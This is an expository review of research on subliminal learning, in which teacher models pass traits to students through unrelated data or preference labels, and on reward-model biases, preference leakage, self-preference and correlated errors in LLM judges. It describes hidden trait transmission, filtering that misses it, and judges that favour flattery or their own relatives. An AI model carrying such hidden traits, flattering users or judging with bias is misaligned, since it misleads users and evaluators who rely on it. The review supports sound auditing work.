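Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that subliminal learning is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it has. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 correction to it has only about 65,500.

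In these tests, the effect was strongest at a middle rank. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8 and had vanished by rank 128, while the preference for owls peaked at rank 64, at 21.4%. Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, did not pass on the preference. If that held generally, the risk would be small for most large open pipelines, since their developers can afford full fine-tuning.

The peak at middle ranks does not hold generally. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and transmission was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so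 3% of the time.

When Feng and colleagues then increased the number of lists to 500,000, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset was less effective, as high-rank students that went through 10,000 lists 40 times showed less of the preference than students that saw 25,800 different lists twice. Their explanation is that a student can memorise a few examples, but with many it is simpler to learn what they have in common, including the teacher's bias.

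The LoRA paper's finding that full fine-tuning blocks the effect therefore holds for small datasets, but its claim that LoRA is the cause is wrong. Open pipelines often use hundreds of thousands of examples, so full fine-tuning alone is not a safeguard.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context, and Feng and colleagues' results don't contradict this. Qwen's default instructions tell the model that it is Qwen, made by Alibaba. The student that mentioned cats in 39.0% of its answers under these instructions did so in only 2.6% without them. An auditor who tests a model with different instructions from those used in training could easily miss an inherited trait.

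### Traits that arrive as their neighbours

An auditor could also miss a trait by looking for exactly the one the teacher had. In October 2026, Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher's trait z changes a student's probability of giving some other answer z′:

SL(z, z′) = average of log(probability of z′ after training / probability of z′ before)

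The experiments covered sets of 30 colours, cities or animals, and used five open models and several kinds of data, including numbers, computer code and solutions to mathematics problems. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". With a teacher that preferred vermilion, the natural logarithm of the student's probability was higher than a control student's by 10.89 for "red", 6.21 for "scarlet" and only 0.16 for "vermilion". This made "vermilion" about 1.2 times as likely and "red" more than 50,000 times as likely, though "red" started from a very low probability.

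The teacher's own trait gained the most in about 25% of the 900 cases, compared with the 3% expected if all 30 answers had been equally likely to gain most. In the other 678 cases (75.3%), some other answer gained more. In all 30 test conditions, traits related to the teacher's gained more on average than unrelated ones.

If values pass from teacher to student the way colours do, a teacher's mild tendency to defer to users might become flattery in the student. Nobody has tested this example, and Zhao and Zhong studied only teacher-student pairs with the same base model.

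### When teacher and student have different bases

GPT-4 and Claude don't share a base model with any open-weight Llama, Qwen or Olmo model, so the central question for open pipelines that use proprietary teachers is whether subliminal learning can occur across different base models.

Several experiments found no sign of traits passing from teacher to student. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers generated by Ai2's OLMo, and OLMo students on numbers generated by Qwen. When the OLMo teacher preferred dogs, the Qwen student chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. With a Qwen teacher, the OLMo student's rate of choosing dogs rose only from 11.9% to 13.2%, and a preference for tigers fell.

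Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested an ability instead of a preference. They trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters in words, reaching 97.6% accuracy, then had it answer ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. In the best setup, training on these answers raised the counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27% to 59.8%. The accuracy of a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron barely changed, going from 9.8% to 9.5%.

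Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between base models. They ran thousands of trials with small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, and counted how often a student favored the teacher's preferred animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
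|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Far fewer such students would appear by chance, so a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. But the effect across different base models is small, and the strongest cases in Pythia often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

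Tang and colleagues found that transfer was more consistent and took less training when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the signal came from the probabilities of animal names, which the teacher raised even when no animal appeared in the text. Proprietary services rarely provide full probabilities, so this kind of transfer matters mainly for open-weight teachers.

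Real training data can carry more than the number experiments suggest, because responses in open pipelines are mostly prose. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Rules and a model judge then remove every answer that seems to refer to the country. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when they belong to a different model family. Feng and colleagues report that later investigation found faint traces of the preference in the filtered answers, and that people and model judges can often spot them. If so, the students are learning the preference from the meaning of the text in the ordinary way, which doesn't require them to share a base model with the teacher.

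A Llama model trained on GPT-4o's text therefore probably inherits little through meaningless patterns, but it may inherit any attitude the text expresses, even faintly. Keyword filters like those Ai2 used for Tulu 3 remove the teacher's name but leave such attitudes in place.

Hidden patterns are a greater concern when a Qwen model teaches another model built on the same Qwen base, which can easily happen because developers often use Qwen as a teacher. The teacher's trait could have come from somewhere else. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of students and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones.

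### Traits in a judge's choices

A trait can pass on even if the teacher writes nothing and someone only selects the data. Feng and colleagues tested a technique called logit-linear selection, which picks pairs from an existing preference dataset. It scores each pair by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" increases a model's leaning towards the preferred response:

w = (log-probability gap with the instruction) − (log-probability gap without it)

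The gap is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and w is how much the instruction increases that gap. If the gap is 2.6 with the instruction and 2.0 without it, w is 0.6. DPO on the highest-scoring pairs made students from the same base model prefer owls, even when the pairs came from Stack Exchange or other existing datasets. The pairs were chosen deliberately, but the experiment shows that filtering human-written responses can pass on a trait.

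A judge's preference labels can also pass on its traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz et al., 2026), a neutral Qwen model wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a copy of the same model that favoured a particular animal supplied the preference labels. Training the student on those labels with DPO moved it towards the judge's animal, and training it on swapped labels moved it away, although the results varied between animals.

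Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of effect when a judge scored the student's responses during RL. They ran 48 versions of the experiment, two of which failed a validity check, and established transfer in 17. The shifts were small. On their measure, a shift of 0.035 changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%, and in several of the 17 versions the student's actual choice of animal hardly changed. Some judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced their students' answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family.

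In both studies, the judge's signal came from the probability it assigned to the student's text. GPT-4.1-mini instead scored DR Tulu's responses against a written rubric, which leaves less room for hidden preferences. It also had a different base model from DR Tulu. Proprietary judges are more likely to influence students through the overt preferences in their ratings than through hidden signals.

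### Values from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it has leanings before it sees any preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured these leanings in ten leading open reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This ranks every one-token answer, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thinks to try.

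To interpret the rankings, the researchers used published word lists for two broad dimensions from psychology. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". Across 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, Llama-based models favoured agency and Gemma-based models favoured communion. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included 2.33 agency words for Llama and none for Gemma. In one pair of models from the same developer and trained on the same preference data, the Llama-based model put "Freedom" first and the Gemma-based model put "Love" first.

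Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models. To compare two models directly, they scored each token by

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. The second factor is the reward that DPO would infer if Llama were a further-trained version of Gemma. The first stops very unlikely tokens from dominating. A token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 scores 0.48, while one that goes from a billionth to a millionth scores almost zero despite its much larger ratio. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" the second lowest, below which was only a formatting symbol.

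They then trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. In tests with a second dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, but that was not enough to close the gap between Qwen and either Llama or Gemma. Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed clearly, though their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

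The two reward models in each pair were trained on the same labels, so the labels can't explain the difference between them. A team that paid people for every preference label could therefore still get a reward model that partly reflects Meta's or Google's choices. The reward model could also pick up traits from GPT-4 or Claude if text they generated was in the base model's training data, which the developers of most open-weight models don't publish.

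One-word answers are a narrow measure of values. The experiments also test only the reward models, so they don't show how differently a chat model would behave after RL with each one.

### A taste for jargon and vagueness

Reward models also favour certain styles of writing, and the preference data is a more likely source of this bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined five features common in model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite a response to each one to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair.

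Skew is how often a model prefers the exaggerated version, and the miscalibration rate is how often its choice conflicts with the human majority. Four reward models trained on Skywork's data preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too, so miscalibration for that feature was only about 15%. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, which is worse than chance. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over all five features.

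Proprietary judges had similar problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering response roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The four reward models chose it about as often as people did. A developer who used one of the three proprietary judges in training would probably reward flattery more than human annotators would.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of Skywork's training pairs to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have exaggerated these tendencies. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the model's choice and −0.12 with the human choice.

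Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels in Skywork's data as human preferences, but most came from ArmoRM, which learned mainly from GPT-4's ratings. The 65.5% figure may therefore reflect GPT-4's preference for lists as much as people's. Separating the two would require training the same reward model once on human labels and once on GPT-4 labels for the same responses, which this study did not do.

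Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases overall by training the reward models further on pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in the RewardBench score, but miscalibration rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the correction went too far. The added training also created a new dependency on GPT-4o, which wrote the exaggerated responses that the models learned to reject.

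## What happens when the judge is related to the teacher?

Many open models learn from GPT-4, and their published scores also come from GPT-4. Zephyr's developers trained it on GPT-4's ratings and used GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench to show that the training had worked. Sharma and colleagues' study of AI feedback also used one model as both training judge and evaluation judge. If a student model has learned its teacher's preferences, the teacher will probably overrate its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and measured it in controlled experiments.

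### How to measure preference leakage

Preference leakage occurs when a judge scores a student model higher than an equally capable, unrelated judge would, because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. It resembles test questions leaking into training data, except that the judge's preferences leak instead.

Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the judge and the generator can be related. The two can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, through further training or by learning from its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo do.

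The experiments use two generators, A and B, and train one student on each generator's responses. A and B then both judge the two students' answers against each other. If WR(A, B) is the win rate that judge B gives student A, and avg(A) is the average of the two judges' win rates for student A, the leakage score is

score = ½ · [ (WR(A, A) − avg(A)) / avg(A) + (WR(B, B) − avg(B)) / avg(B) ]

Suppose judge A gives student A 62% of the wins and judge B gives it 48%. The average is 55%, so judge A's figure is too high by 7/55, or 12.7%. Student B gets the remaining wins, 52% from judge B, its own teacher, and 38% from judge A. Its average is 45%, so judge B's figure is too high by 7/45, or 15.6%. The leakage score is the mean of the two percentages, about 14%.

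If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to D / (4m(1 − m)), where D is the gap between the two judges' win rates for student A and m is the average of those two rates. The denominator is close to 1 when the students are evenly matched, so the score is roughly equal to the gap. The score doesn't show which judge is at fault. If people would have given student A 60% of the wins, nearly all of the 14-point gap would come from judge B.

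### Which judges favour their students?

In the main experiment, three generators (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues then used SFT to train students on the answers. They started from the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, because the chat versions might already have learned from other models.

The students were then tested on two benchmarks that normally use a GPT-4 model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions and corrects for judges' bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 harder questions, and its ranking of models correlates at 0.967 with the ranking from LMArena, a public site where people vote on pairs of answers. Even with a correlation that high, a few models could still rank slightly too high.

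The table gives the average leakage score over both benchmarks, including later tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

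The large scores are clearly not due to chance, but their exact size depends on details such as the wording of the judges' instructions. When Li and colleagues reworded those instructions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. Smaller students also tended to have higher scores, perhaps because they mostly learn surface features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting.

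The near-zero result for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favours its own student. It could also mean that both favour the same student, since the score measures only disagreement between the judges. If both judges overrated GPT-4o's student by 8 points, the leakage score would be zero.

Three annotators compared answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their majority votes, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least. The result helps a little but isn't conclusive, because an unbiased Llama would still have exposed any bias in GPT-4o. The uncertainty matters to a developer who trains on GPT-4o's responses and then switches to Llama as an open-weight judge. The score would barely change, which could mean that it was fair all along or that Llama favours the same answers as GPT-4o.

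### Leakage through an intermediate model

Li and colleagues used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students to test weaker relationships and other training methods.

| Relationship or method | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge generated the data (SFT) | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
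| Judge from the same series as the generator | 8.9% |
| Judge from an older series of the same family | 2.8% |
| Judge only chose between responses (DPO) | 5.2% |
| Four examples in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

The inheritance results matter most for hidden dependence. Li and colleagues trained a Mistral model on a judge's responses, had it write new responses, and trained a fresh Mistral on those. The second student was not trained on any text from GPT-4o or Gemini, but its leakage score was almost as high as the first's. A developer could therefore use data from an open-weight model without knowing that the model had been trained on GPT-4o's responses, and get an inflated score from GPT-4o. The test covered only one intermediate model, with the same base as the final student. That model also supplied all of the final student's training data, whereas real chains are usually more diluted.

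Li and colleagues mixed the generators' responses with human-written data or with responses from many other models. The leakage score fell as the generators' share of the data shrank, but they found no threshold below which it disappeared.

The low score for the older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, may have two causes. They differ more from the generators, and they are also weaker. Weaker judges make more random errors, which move both students' win rates closer to 50% and shrink any gap between them.

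In the DPO experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preference labels. The student first went through SFT on data that Li and colleagues describe as human-written, then wrote two responses to each prompt, and the judge picked one. The score of 5.2% suggests that a training judge can inflate a later evaluation without writing anything the student imitates. Li and colleagues attribute the drop from 23.6% to DPO, which they expect to cause less memorization than SFT. But in this experiment the proprietary models also supplied labels instead of text, so it can't show which change caused the drop. If a developer ran DPO on pairs that GPT-4o had both written and labelled, leakage could well be higher.

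### What the judge responds to

A judge might favour its students because it recognises their responses. Li and colleagues asked each judge whether a response came from a model trained on its data, and the judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. BERT, a small language model, was trained to tell which of three students had written a response, and it was right 82.4% of the time. The responses therefore contain patterns that identify the student, but the judges couldn't use them to recognise their students when asked.

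Li and colleagues tested what that signature consists of by having Qwen3-8B rewrite the responses to remove one kind of feature at a time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the original formatting and 11.2% without the original wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% without the original style or formatting, and hardly fell without the original wording. Every rewrite also makes the responses sound a little more like Qwen, which could by itself make the students harder to tell apart. At least half of the leakage remained after every rewrite, so style and formatting are part of the cause but probably not all of it.

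Leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming, where answers can be good in different ways. Alignment benchmarks consist mostly of questions with no single right answer, so they are more exposed to leakage than mathematics tests.

### Self-preference and family preference

Preference leakage differs from self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own answers. Self-preference is easy to overstate, since a strong judge may prefer its own answers only because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score for its own answer with a separate reference judgement of that answer's quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is hard, and proposes subtracting the rate at which it picks another model's similarly bad answer.

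With such corrections, self-preference varies a lot between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it strong in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but negative in Llama 3 8B. *UDA* (2025) found that on Arena-Hard, models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

A judge can also favour models from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open-weight families, and no judge saw its own answers. Qwen judges gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, well above what they gave the other families, but Qwen was also the strongest of the four. A fair comparison uses the other families' judges, who gave the same Qwen answers 54.4% support, so the family preference was 7.6 points. Yi, the weakest family, showed the same 7.6-point preference, although its judges had looked unbiased when only their own ratings were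 compared.

The bias averaged 6.7 points across the four families. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2.0, so it could easily reorder a leaderboard.

Familiarity seems to explain much of this. Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge, token for token, as text from other models. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. The same mechanism could explain preference leakage, because training on a teacher's responses makes the student's text more predictable to the teacher. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference, and their study didn't include distilled students.

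Evidence from real leaderboards is more limited. Li and colleagues compared the ranks of about 40 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, and LMArena, where people vote. The three Vicuna models, which were trained on ChatGPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. The GPT-4 model used as the judge also ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval. With so few models, such small differences could have other causes.

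Preference leakage also makes some earlier results harder to interpret, such as the higher AlpacaEval score that Tulu 3 got from training on WildChat. The GPT-4 replies in that data may have made Tulu 3 more helpful, or they may have made its replies more like the text a GPT-4 judge scores highly.

### Reward models favour their own base

Reward models have a similar bias. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) used reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to score responses from eight models to 977 prompts. Because reward models use different scales, the study compared their rankings. Reward models built on each base model ranked responses from that model, or its close relatives, slightly but significantly higher than the other reward models did.

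The bias held regardless of which preference data the reward models were trained on, but training on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses from Tulu models, increased the preference for Tulu's responses. A benchmark with responses from only one model family would therefore favour reward models built on that family. This is partly why RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models.

During training, a related reward model can help. Malik and colleagues used RL to improve a Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on a set of benchmarks. Reasonably accurate reward models built on Tulu raised the average to about 60. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored higher on RewardBench 2 but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same base model. An unrelated judge is desirable for evaluation, but this result is a reason not to require one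 for training.

### Can developers correct a biased judge?

Li and colleagues tested corrections on human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4's students, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They measured error bias, the rate at which the judge wrongly picks the related response minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects it. If GPT-4 chose the related response in 30% of the cases where people preferred the other one, and rejected it in 12.2% of the cases where people preferred it, the error bias would be 17.8 percentage points.

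The actual error bias was 17.8 before any correction. Telling the judge to be impartial did not reduce it (18.3), nor did paraphrasing (18.7). Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6, while subtracting one overall correction raised it to 20.7. Only contextual calibration, which estimates the bias separately for each kind of comparison from similar labelled examples, helped much, reducing the error bias to 7.3.

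The paper describes these comparisons in two ways. Under one description, the other response always comes from GPT-4 itself, so the test may have measured some self-preference along with leakage.

Hiding the models' names doesn't effectively correct for self-preference either. In a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that self-preference was slightly lower when judges knew which model had written each answer. Removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken the self-preference.

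Calibrating for a known relationship requires knowing which models learned from the judge, and nobody may know this when the dependence is hidden. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a correction that handles many groups of answers at once, including groups nobody named in advance. Its guarantee covers only biases that show up in the information available about each answer. That might include a judge's bias about a student whose style resembles its teacher's, but the paper did not test the method on hidden teachers.

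### Testing whether judges err together

Choosing a judge from another company helps only if that judge is actually independent. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, first posted in April 2026, test for independence by looking at mistakes. Two good models will agree on many right answers, so agreement alone proves little, but they have less reason to fail on the same easy questions. The main measure is the behavioral entanglement index (BEI):

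BEI(i, j) = (1/T) Σ aₜ · (Yᵢₜ · Yⱼₜ − pᵢₜ · pⱼₜ)

Here T is the number of questions, and Yᵢₜ is 1 if model i gets question t wrong and 0 otherwise. The term pᵢₜ is the probability that model i fails a question as difficult as t, and aₜ is the share of the other models that get question t right. If failures are independent once difficulty is known, BEI is zero on average.

Suppose 90% of the other models answer a question correctly, and models i and j each fail such questions 10% of the time. If both fail, the question adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89 to the sum. If only 20% of the others answer correctly, and i and j each fail such questions 80% of the time, a joint failure adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.07.

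A companion measure, cumulative information gain (CIG), applies to multiple-choice questions that both models get wrong:

CIG(i, j) = (1/T) Σ (−log cₜ) · (Zₜ − cₜ)

Zₜ is 1 if the models choose the same wrong option, and cₜ is the probability of that happening by chance, given how likely other models are to choose each option. A match counts for more when cₜ is lower.

Kuai and colleagues estimated both measures for 18 models from six families, using 1,000 biology and psychology questions. They then had three of the models judge answers to 1,000 law and business questions and checked whether each judge was too generous to particular models. For example, if 90% of the answers a judge marks as correct really are correct, but only 80% of those from one model are, the judge is over-endorsing that model.

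Judges over-endorsed models that shared their mistakes. The rank correlation was 0.508 for BEI and 0.520 for CIG, and on a separate set of mathematics problems it was 0.441 and 0.457. A plain correlation of the models' errors barely predicted over-endorsement. However, BEI's result on mathematics is fragile because it was significant only with the weighting shown above.

Using models from different companies did little to avoid dependence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the second-highest CIG, at 0.0525, behind a pair of closely related Llama models. GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, came next at 0.0523. The method can't show why the CIG between Claude and GPT-4o was so high. They may have been trained on similar data, or one may have been trained on text the other generated.

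### What a panel from different companies can fix

A panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. In the worked example of the leakage score, averaging the two judges' results gives student A 55% of the wins, which is correct if the judges' biases are equal and opposite.

Even when diluted, the bias still favors models distilled from a panel member. Suppose GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude form a panel, and each gives its own students 14 points more than the other two do. On average, every distilled student still gets about 5 extra points. A model trained only on human-written data has no relative on the panel and gets none, so models with the most independent training would be at a disadvantage. The choice of judges also changes individual results. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, unbalanced panels reached a different outcome from a panel with one judge per family in 18.5% of comparisons.

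Panels do much less about mistakes that the judges share. The standard formula for how many independent votes k judges are worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using questions that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

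In each of the panel's three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kuai and colleagues' own reweighting had a similarly small effect. It reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for simple majority voting and 88.1% for weighting the judges by accuracy alone.

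Earlier work found that panels of smaller models beat single large judges, but Kohli points out that that work compared panels with the average judge. In his tests, the panel was never clearly better than its best member, although identifying that member requires reliable labels.

Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench 2 questions. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between different Gemini models. On a dataset of human safety preferences, the three frontier models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, and their errors had a similar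 correlation of 0.60.

These correlations also affect benchmark labels. For its factuality questions, RewardBench 2 kept only items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed. This filter catches mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes that both make.

Results from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues show that judges often make the same mistakes, but they don't show that Claude overrates models trained on GPT's responses. The near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and Llama would be consistent with that kind of shared taste, but nobody has tested for it directly.

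Mixing different kinds of judges seems to add more independence than mixing judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, though the three frontier models alone were slightly more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%). An open-weight judge trained on GPT-4 outputs, as Prometheus was, may add less independence than the "open-weight" label suggests.

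Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted labels and counting each question once, instead of treating every judge's vote as separate evidence. In one set of 100-question tests, counting votes separately made the difference between two sets of responses look statistically significant 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each question counted once.

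## Which method worked, and which gains came from the stronger model?

A fair evaluation can show that one model is better than another without showing why. Zephyr's training, for example, went from SFT on GPT-3.5's text to DPO on GPT-4's ratings. The second stage introduced both a new algorithm and a stronger proprietary model, so Zephyr's high score can't show which of them helped.

When researchers separated the effect of the method from that of the stronger model in 2024, most of the benefit of AI feedback seemed to come from using a judge stronger than the teacher. Newer experiments suggest that feedback can still help after SFT on a larger model's responses, especially through RL. The gain varies a lot with the base model and with how well the researchers tuned the alternatives.

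### Four models instead of two

Suppose a team trains a model on a weak teacher's responses, adds feedback from a strong judge, and sees the score rise from 50 to 62. To find out what the feedback contributed, the team also needs two models trained on the judge's own responses, one with feedback and one without. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Teacher | SFT only | SFT, then AI feedback | Gain from feedback |
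|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Strong | 63 | 64 | 1 |

Feedback adds 12 points after the weak teacher and 1 point after the strong one. In this two-by-two factorial design, the difference between the two gains (1 − 12 = −11) is the interaction. If it were zero, feedback would add the same amount with either teacher. A large negative interaction suggests that the strong model provides much the same benefit as a teacher and as a judge.

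A team that changed both the feedback and the teacher at once would go from 50 to 64. It would credit 12 of the 14 points to feedback and 2 to the teacher if it counted the feedback first, but 13 to the teacher and 1 to feedback if it counted the teacher first. Both splits are valid, so it is more informative to report all four scores: 50 with neither change, 62 with only the feedback changed, 63 with only the teacher changed, and 64 with both.

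Even comparing four models can't separate the algorithm's effect from the strong judge's, because every model in the feedback column has both. Separating them would take a fifth model, trained with feedback from a weak judge. If that feedback raised the score from 50 to 60, most of the original 12-point gain would have come from the algorithm. If it raised the score only to 51, most of the gain would have come from the strong judge.

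### GPT-4 as teacher and as judge

Sharma and colleagues ran nearly this experiment in their study of AI feedback. They used about 46,000 ShareGPT prompts, each with answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. They trained several base models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Yi, in two ways.

The SFT models learned from a teacher's answers to all the prompts, while the feedback models learned from its answers to only 10% of them. For the other 90%, a judge compared the teacher's answer with one from the model itself, and DPO trained the model on the judge's choices. The feedback models lost little by using SFT on so few prompts, because SFT on 10% of the prompts worked almost as well as SFT on all of them.

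Sharma and colleagues scored the models with the original AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. The judge, either GPT-4 or Claude, was the same model that had provided the training preferences, and it had the same instructions in both roles. That should have favoured the feedback models, which had been trained on those preferences with DPO.

After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, feedback raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most base models, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But SFT alone on the judge's answers matched or beat feedback for every base model. When the same model, either GPT-4 or Claude, was both teacher and judge, feedback added little or nothing.

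The study also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that scores the model's new responses with a reward model. When applied to a Mistral model trained on GPT-3.5's answers, PPO added at most 3.4 points and DPO added 14.4. Replacing GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4's for SFT added about 20. PPO's small gain may be due to a small computing budget, so it is weak evidence about RL in general.

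SFT on GPT-4's answers may have won partly because of preference leakage, since GPT-4 was also the grader and leakage appears to be stronger after SFT on a judge's responses than after DPO on its labels. Leakage is less likely to explain why feedback added so little after GPT-4 SFT, because both models in that comparison were trained on GPT-4's answers.

### Why imitation beat feedback

Llama 7B may have gained little because its responses were too poor to learn from. Sharma and colleagues tested this by swapping the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the win rates after DPO.

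| Base model | Preferences between Llama 7B's responses | Preferences between Mistral 7B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Using Mistral's responses raised either model's score by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Starting from Mistral instead of Llama raised the score by 23.5 points. The base model therefore mattered far more than which model's responses the judge had compared.

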